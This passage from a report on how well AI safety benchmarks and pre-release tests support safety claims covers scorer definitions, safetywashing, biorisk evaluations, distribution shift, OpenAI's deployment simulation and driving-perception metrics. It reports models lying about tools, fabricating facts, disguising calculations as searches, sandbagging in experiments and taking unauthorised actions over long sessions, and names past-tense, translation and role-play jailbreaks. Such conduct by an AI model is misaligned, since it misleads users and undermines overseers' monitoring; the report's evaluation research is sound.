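Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much the definition of an unsafe answer can matter. They took five safety benchmarks, all based on the usage policies of major AI providers, and separated each one's prompts from its scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions and scale. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers then judged the same answers. For the prompts from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, the results were:

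| Scorer | What counts towards an unsafe score | Unsafe rate for the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer to the question | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer without a refusal | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a usage policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

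A developer who switched from the first scorer to the last could report an eightfold improvement without changing the model. For a claim about usable weapon instructions, the JailbreakBench rule comes closest to measuring the relevant error, while the ForbiddenQuestions rule would count many harmless replies as failures. Part of the spread may come from mistakes by the judges, since the scorers don't all use the same judge model and the study didn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the definition of failure.

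The choice of benchmark also affected how models ranked on safety, mostly in the middle of the ranking. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every condition that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, while a model adapted for finance moved across nine rank positions. Benchmark results agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud, but poorly on privacy, political campaigning and hate.

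Even with a suitable definition of harm, the formula that turns verdicts into a score can reward the wrong behaviour. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score is F1, calculated from the precision and recall of the "unsafe" labels as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, even though all of them can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

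When a benchmark measures a proxy for safety, the imperfect link between the two limits how much a result can change the odds that a model is safe, and adding test items doesn't raise that limit. Suppose that 90% of safe models reliably refuse harmful requests, but so do 40% of unsafe models, which cause harm by complying with requests that look innocent. Then even knowing for certain that a model reliably refuses multiplies the odds that it is safe by only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Passing a very good refusal test, which 95% of reliable refusers and 5% of other models pass, multiplies the odds by about 2.1.

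### How often benchmark authors check validity

Yu and colleagues coded their 210 safety benchmarks by hand, with a second author checking each assignment, and they treat the counts as indicative. They found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only for risks defined in advance, and just two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. About 68% use isolated, single-turn interactions. Only 38% base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Thirty-six benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

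A benchmark for one known risk can be good evidence about that risk, but using it to support a broader claim is a problem. Only 34% of the benchmarks specify which risks they leave out.

Bean and colleagues studied language-model benchmarks in general, most of which measure capabilities. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and with a language model, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445. About 78% of these papers define what they are trying to measure, but nearly half of the definitions are contested, including those of terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks, and 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% present any evidence of construct validity, and although the other benchmarks may be valid, their papers give readers no particular reason to think so.

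*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu et al., 2025) uses an approach from reliability engineering to examine 26 popular benchmarks. It lists 57 failure modes, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision, and 196 possible mitigations. Its rating system, BenchRisk, assumes that every failure will happen unless the benchmark's authors have done something to prevent it. A benchmark earns points for reducing the likelihood or severity of failures, and is scored from 0 to 100 on each of comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity.

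AILuminate, a safety benchmark whose authors include a member of the BenchRisk team, had the highest average score, 74, but scored only 51 for comprehensiveness. RealToxicityPrompts, an older test of toxic language, averaged 25. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against the risk of defining a task too broadly to cover it. The ratings are expert judgements of documented practices, and McGregor and colleagues didn't measure how often each benchmark had led anyone to a wrong decision.

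Judging a benchmark's quality is also partly subjective. When five BenchRisk authors separately rated the same benchmark, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues report 0.52 for papers that two people reviewed.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A larger model trained on more data usually does better on most tests. If its safety score also rises, the developer may present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*. To see how common the problem was, they combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most, and it captured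 about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scaling every benchmark so that a higher score meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
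| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks measured something close to general capability. For example, scores on tests of ethical knowledge rose with capability, but scores on tests of jailbreak resistance did not.

The choice of formula can decide the result here too. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, can be broken down as

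Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The first term is the calibration error. The second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, however badly it judges its own confidence. In Ren and colleagues' comparison of chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while an error measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

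A high correlation between a benchmark score and capability seriously weakens a developer's claim that safety work caused an improvement, because a more capable model would probably have scored better anyway. The correlation matters less for a claim about how often a specific harm occurs. If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the cause. But more capable models also know more about weapons, so a score that rises with capability can't support a general claim that they are safer.

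Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the study more broadly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and got similar results for models released before and after October 2024. Scores on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to be more strongly related to capability than to one another. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often disagreed, with correlations near or below zero for some pairs. This may be because a word like "bias" can cover several properties. But a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did.

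One example from Desai and colleagues is BBQ, which is often the only bias test that companies report for a new model. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The researchers also found that tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests, succeeded in measuring clearly different things. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

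Refusal may not be a single property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that several underlying dimensions predicted models' responses to harmful requests far better than one did. If refusal does consist of several properties, a model's overall refusal rate is a poor guide to how it handles any particular kind of request.

All these correlations depend on which models the researchers include. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that recognised harmless records well in R-Judge tended to do badly on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and performance on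 this test was −0.44 in the original group of 21 models, but only −0.16 in an expanded group of 40.

### A low score as proof of inability

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviews what eight AI companies had published about whether their models could help people make biological weapons. Ho and Berg argue that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is very ambiguous. A model that can't answer questions about virology probably won't guide an amateur through making a virus, but one that answers them all may still be of little use, because the work also takes manual skill, equipment and a laboratory.

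The content of the tests adds to the ambiguity. In ProtocolQA, for example, a model has to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test better. It covers practical troubleshooting, and expert virologists averaged 22.1% on it in their own specialities. By mid-2025 models were outscoring the experts on that test too, and were scoring near the maximum on most of the other public tests.

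Once a model scores high on tests of dangerous capabilities, its developer can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks those capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, although they didn't consider the tests strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make such weapons.

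Other claims of inability from the same period had less support. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained that companies rarely explained why their results indicated safety or what result would have changed their minds. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not crossed its high-risk threshold for biology, but the model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests the company reported. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests without a human comparison. A reader can't work out a likelihood ratio from such a report, because it doesn't indicate how a dangerous model would have scored.

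A low score can also result from under-elicitation, the failure to bring out an ability the model has. For example, testers may mark a correct answer wrong because of its format or let the model give up early. Real users can fix such problems. Stein-Perlman, who chose his examples as bad cases, cites cyber tests on which one of Meta's models scored 5%. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods and got 100%. The model still didn't have dangerous cyber capabilities, but Meta's tests couldn't have shown that.

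The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 65% of the time, which is the relevant figure if the user can recognise a good result. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with a single attempt at each task. It then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

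Ho and Berg's asymmetry between low and high scores therefore depends on good elicitation. If a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the testers would have missed a dangerous capability, a low score can multiply her odds that the model is safe by at most about 3.3. The testers can reduce that doubt by reporting which tools the model had, how many attempts it got and how much its score rose as they improved their methods. If the score was still rising when they stopped, it is better to treat it as a lower bound on what the model can do. These steps may not help if a model underperforms on purpose, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed this in experiments.

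### When an imperfect proxy is still evidence

Kaur argues that we should ask which propositions safety benchmarks establish, and rejects the conclusion that they are close to worthless. A proxy can support a claim without being identical to the property in it, as long as a good result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Refusal met this condition in the example where it slightly more than doubled the odds. Developers can measure how closely a proxy follows its target by making forecasts before a release and checking them afterwards.

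*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting how misbehaviour will change when a new model is released, using several of OpenAI's GPT-5 series models. OpenAI's standard evaluation uses difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The simulation takes ordinary conversations with the previous model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the instances of misbehaviour. For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, and the simulation 92%.

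If each method is equally accurate for rises and falls, a prediction from the difficult prompts multiplies the odds that the change will go in that direction by about 1.2 (0.2 bits of evidence), while a prediction from the simulation multiplies them by 11.5 (3.5 bits). The percentages rest on few cases, since the difficult prompts covered only content that OpenAI disallows, which is nine of the 20 types of misbehaviour. The difficult prompts were nearly useless for forecasting these changes, though such prompts can still help find rare and severe failures.

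The simulation was much less reliable for exact rates. For one type of misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Over all 20 types, it was no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more accurate than that assumption for most of the types whose frequency had changed substantially, where a forecast is most useful.

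Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders before and after release. Their results therefore show how well a test predicts the graders' verdicts on real conversations, and any harm that the graders fail to detect is missing from both the forecast and the outcome. To check whether those verdicts match actual harm, a developer would need records of that harm, which are much harder to collect.

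A proxy that worked for past models may also stop working. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes how a measure can diverge from its target once developers optimise for the measure. Suppose developers start training their models to pass the refusal test, and the share of unsafe models that reliably refuse rises from 40% to 80%, while the share of safe models that do so stays at 90%. Even if the test measures refusal perfectly, finding that a model reliably refuses now multiplies the odds that it is safe by about 1.1, down from 2.25.

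## Whether test results carry over to real use

A refusal test can measure refusal accurately and still mislead, because users send a different mix of requests from the one in the test. This difference between the test and deployment distributions is called distribution shift. Suppose a model answers every harmful request in one particular language and refuses all the others. If 1 in 10,000 requests in the testers' pool is in that language, the model has a 95% chance of refusing every request in a random sample of 520. If users of a service write 90% of their harmful requests in that language, the same model would answer 90% of the harmful requests it receives there.

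Kaur's general argument uses the same construction. However many items a test has, inputs on which the model always fails can be rare enough in the test distribution for the test to miss them, yet make up almost all of the deployment distribution. A test with no failures therefore limits the failure rate in use only if we also assume something about how the two distributions are related.

One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most w times the rate on the test distribution. With 520 clean items, the 95% upper bound of 0.57% becomes about 2.9% if w is 5. But if users send even one kind of input that the test leaves out completely, no value of w is large enough. It is then clearer to split the rate in two:

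rate in use = (1 − g) × rate on covered inputs + g × rate on uncovered inputs

where g is the share of use that the test doesn't cover. Take the claim that a model gives usable weapon instructions in fewer than one in a million conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is of an uncovered kind, the model must fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those, even if it never fails anywhere else. The test provides no evidence about that, so the developer needs some other reason to believe it.

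Poor coverage also limits how much a clean result can raise confidence, as doubt about the test does. If a reviewer thinks 40% of unsafe models misbehave only on kinds of input missing from the test, a clean result can multiply her odds that the model is safe by at most 2.5.

### How far benchmark requests are from ordinary ones

Kaur compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. She scored similarity in two ways, first by shared words and phrases and then by meaning, as represented by a small neural network. The benchmark requests were more similar to one another, averaging 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, than to the real messages, where they averaged only 0.057 and 0.055.

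By two other measures of distance, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real messages. Both tests are unusual, so good scores on both are little evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary conversations.

The comparison doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly records ordinary use, and harmful requests would be expected to differ from ordinary ones. Kaur points out that a benchmark could be far from ordinary use and still close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks. She knows of none, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

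Similar wording is also a poor guide to similar failure rates. A model may refuse two unrelated requests, then answer one of them when a user rephrases it in the past tense. Kaur cites published attacks that do this, and others that use translation, codes or role-play. Comparing failure rates on different kinds of input is more useful for a safety claim, since text similarity can only suggest where those rates might differ.

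### Reweighting by what users ask

If testers know the failure rate for each type of input, they can calculate the rate for any mix of those types:

rate in use = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₖfₖ

Here pᵢ is the share of type i in real use and fᵢ is the failure rate on that type. Yu and colleagues applied this to AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, for the categories of self-harm and hate, which were mentioned earlier, and two others. They took the shares from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The results for Claude 3 Haiku were:

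| Type of request | Share refused | Share of real queries | Harmful answers per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. A misprint in the main text's summary table swaps the refusal rates and final figures for violence with those for sexual content, but leaves the shares in place. Multiplying that table's columns as printed would give about 150 for violence and 900 for sexual content.

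Sexual content accounts for 90% of the estimated total. The four failure rates average about 10%, but weighting them by how often people make each type of request raises the average to 18.5%, because the model does worst on the most common type.

Weighting can also change which model looks safer. In the same data, Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the smaller version of Llama 3 in every category except sexual content, and its average refusal rate was slightly higher, at 85% against 83%. Yet Opus had the higher weighted total, with about 2,000 harmful answers per 100,000 queries against 1,370 for Llama. Yu and colleagues write that their method preserves the ranking of models, which is true within a category but not for a total across several. The total also counts an explicit story and encouragement to self-harm as equally bad, so it measures how often the models fail, not how much harm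 they do.

The calculation assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. It also depends on the shares in WildChat, which come from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for letting their conversations be published. Yu and colleagues warn that this sample may be biased.

Assuming a fixed mix of requests is especially doubtful when users are trying to make the model fail. Suppose a model answers 1% of plainly worded harmful requests and 40% of those in the past tense. If one harmful request in 20 is in the past tense, the overall failure rate is about 3%. If the trick spreads and half of the requests use it, the rate rises to 20.5%, although the model hasn't changed. For a claim about determined attackers, the failure rate on the most successful known type of attack is a better starting point than an average, but even that can be too low if someone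 finds a more successful attack.

### Replaying real conversations

Reweighting requires a list of input types, and the list may omit something important. The deployment simulation by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI needs no list because it has a new model continue ordinary conversations that people had with its predecessor. Those conversations already contain each kind of request in the proportion in which people made it.

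The researchers draw the conversations at random and generate the new replies in a copy of the production environment. They count instances of 20 known types of misbehaviour in the replies. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. They also run an automated audit that searches the replies for unfamiliar types. The new model rarely identifies the replayed conversations as tests.

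Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They left out coding agents, business customers and conversations with attached files, so the results don't directly apply to those.

The simulation was most successful at forecasting the direction of large changes. It forecast 12 of 13 correctly (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the difficult prompts in OpenAI's usual test. Across all 27 changes, including small ones, it forecast 20 correctly, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts.

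The percentages make the gap between the two methods look more certain than it is. Among the 13 large changes, the simulation was right five times when the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. But three of those five cases concern extremism, where no model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Nine of the 13 forecasts were also made after OpenAI had released the models.

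Scores on difficult prompts are even harder to convert into real-world rates. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed answers to 21% of the difficult prompts about harassment, about 330 times the rate in real conversations. For sexual content, the test rate was about 60 times the real one. For non-violent wrongdoing, the model gave no disallowed answers to the difficult prompts but about 11 per 100,000 replies in real use, where the simulation had forecast 12. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on such prompts "are not representative of average production traffic". It also runs these tests without the safeguards that surround the model in the product.

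### How wrong the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were far larger. These are six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
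|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that the rate of lying about tools would triple. It was most wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. It forecast a steep fall in this behavior, but the real rate more than tripled.

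The large errors were all underestimates, which is the dangerous direction. The real rate was more than twice the forecast for five of the 20 types, and less than half the forecast for none. Doubling every forecast as a safety margin would still have been too little for those five types, and tripling would have been too little for three. One set of 20 forecasts isn't enough to establish the right margin, but it shows that the median error is a poor basis for one.

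These misses also explain why the simulation was no better on average than assuming unchanged rates, although it was closer for 11 of the 20 types. The scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance penalises a forecast according to how improbable it made the observed count, so errors on common types weigh heavily. The bad forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking cancelled out the gain from the forecast for lying about tools. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 types whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know before the release which types those will be.

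OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before it released GPT-5.4. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Neither set was significantly better than assuming no change. The first set was not significantly better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts (p = 0.13), but the second was (p = 0.006). The team later found an error in the estimates from the difficult prompts, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues say the corrected comparison shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

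### What caused the errors

A forecast can fail because people use the new model differently or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between this run and the real rates came from the simulated environment, since the mix of inputs was the same. They then compared this run with the original simulation, which used conversations from GPT-5.2. Both used the same environment, so any difference between them came from the change in inputs.

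The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT's users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Testers can therefore get the wrong rate even with exactly the right inputs if they don't run the model the way the product does.

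The change in inputs mattered less here, but this was a favourable case because GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in the same product a few months later. For a typical type of misbehaviour, the rate also varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. A forecast based on the most recent conversations would probably have been more accurate than one based on a longer period.

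Simulation is harder for agents because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. At first, it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Misbehaviour rates were also similar in simulated and real sessions.

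OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A comparison like this is more reliable than an exact forecast if the simulation's flaws affect both models about equally, but an error that affects only the new model would still distort it.

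The simulation can also find misbehaviour that nobody had thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have exposed it before the release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the misbehaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

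### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has access to recent private conversations, so an outside auditor needs another source. When Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on these conversations were correct about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons. If the method is equally accurate in both directions, such a prediction multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which is modest but better than the result from the difficult prompts for large changes.

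Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined the same approach with five OpenAI models and 19 types of misbehaviour. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000, but not to check a claim with a narrow margin. When the grader couldn't see the model's private reasoning, as is usual in an outside audit, the average error for the dishonest types of behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

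Six types of misbehaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the rest. Sheahan and Carroll attribute this to the age and content of WildChat. Its conversations are two to three years older than the use they were meant to predict, and two thirds of those sampled contain at most two user messages. An auditor could reasonably use WildChat conversations to estimate how often a chatbot produces hateful text, but they are a poor basis for a claim about an agent that uses tools.

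### When people are part of the system

All the tests so far measure what a model writes. Many safety claims also depend on what people tell the model and what they do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, listed possible conditions and chose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly assigned groups could each consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

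When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

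The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Users also failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

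Two common kinds of benchmark, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, and the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

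Reweighting the exam questions wouldn't have helped, because none of them leave out information needed for an answer, as many real messages do. Deployment simulation would include those incomplete messages. But it replays what users wrote to an earlier model and stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the new model's questions would get the user to mention the missing symptom, or whether the user would follow its advice. A developer has to test the system with people to support a claim about what they will do.

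The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. The participants also read about imaginary symptoms, without the fear or motivation of someone who is ill. The exact gap therefore probably doesn't apply to current chatbots. Still, a developer in 2024 could have cited a 95% success rate to claim that these models would help people recognise their illness, and the claim would have been false for all three.

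### When a new model creates new uses

Experience with earlier models is a poor guide to a new model that can do things they couldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying and sometimes took actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's tests before deployment hadn't captured these failures. They were hard to catch partly because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to a result that no one would have approved.

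Reweighting older conversations could not have fixed this, because earlier models had produced almost no sessions of this kind. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that deployment simulation has the same limit, and say their results aren't evidence that it works when models' abilities change suddenly.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When the company replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reports no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed. The replay is good evidence that the safeguards work against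 the failures OpenAI already knew about. The weeks of monitored use are better evidence about unfamiliar failures, though they cover few users and a short time.

A limited release like this has one advantage over any test before release, because its inputs come from real use of the new model. If a developer reviews 300,000 conversations from the first users and finds no harmful answer, the rule of three puts the failure rate for those users below about 1 in 100,000, provided the conversations are independent and the reviewers would have noticed a failure. Applying that figure to everyone else also assumes that later users will ask for similar things, which is doubtful if the first users were the developer's own employees.

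## Perception systems: from detection scores to dangerous misses

A chatbot's developer can rarely predict which wrong answers will hurt someone. Dangerous errors are easier to predict for a car, because its speed and brakes determine which missed objects it could hit. Researchers in automated driving have used this to work out which of a detector's errors matter and how many of those are acceptable.

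### What the usual scores count

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence value. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system ignores every box below it. An evaluator compares the remaining boxes with reference boxes that mark the true positions of the objects. A box counts as correct if it matches a reference box closely enough, for example if their overlap is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Recall is the share of objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its remaining boxes that are correct.

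A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) writes it as the sum of (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ, where Rₙ and Pₙ are the recall and precision at the nth threshold. Suppose a detector finds 50% of objects with no false alarms at a strict threshold, and 90% with 80% precision at a looser one. Its average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.82. Mean average precision averages this figure over classes such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

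All of these scores give every object the same weight. Ceccarelli and Montecchi describe two cars, one driving straight at the car carrying the detector and the other pulling away from it. Missing the oncoming car could cause a collision, and missing the other would have no effect, but both misses lower recall equally. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, point out that choosing a metric means making assumptions about safety, which evaluators rarely state.

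Suppose two detectors each miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, and 200 of the 1,000 stand within braking distance, about the same share as in the test set that Feifel and colleagues examined.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall recall | 95% | 95% |
| Missed within braking distance | 0 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Missed farther away | 50 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| 95% upper bound on the nearby miss rate | 1.5% | about 8% |

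The difference is very unlikely to be luck, because a detector that misses 5% of nearby pedestrians has less than one chance in 28,000 of finding all 200. But counting only the dangerous cases makes the test much smaller, so Detector A could still miss one nearby pedestrian in 67 despite its perfect record at close range.

### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a weight between 0 and 1, based on how far away it is, how close it will come if nothing changes speed or direction, and how soon. For each of these quantities, the evaluator sets a limit beyond which it no longer matters. A quantity x then contributes a partial weight of 1 − (x/limit)², and the partial weights a, b and c combine as

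weight = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

With a distance limit of 20 metres, a car 10 metres away has a partial weight of 0.75 for distance. If its predicted path has a partial weight of 0.5 and its timing has a partial weight of zero, the combined weight is 0.875. In one of the paper's street scenes, a detector missed a very close car, which had a weight of 0.98, and several distant cars, which had weights of zero.

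They used these weights to calculate a new average precision for nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, counting only cars. They tried 1,500 combinations of limits. The weighted ranking differed from the standard one for 567 combinations when a detection had to lie within half a metre of the car's true position, and for 1,425 when it could be up to four metres away.

Many of these changes involved detectors with similar scores. In one example, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi selected from those with the largest changes in rank, the best detector by the standard score (0.874) fell to fourth place. The runner-up (0.872) rose to first, but only 0.0002 separated second place from fourth. At the half-metre limit, the two camera-only detectors ranked last whatever the weights. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, the standard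 scores and a safety-weighted one ranked the same detector first of three on a common test set. Weighting therefore seems most useful for choosing between detectors with similar standard scores.

A different approach is to measure how detection errors affect the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. The metrics of this kind in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) start from the path the planner would choose given every object's true position. An evaluator can then check whether the detector's errors would change that path.

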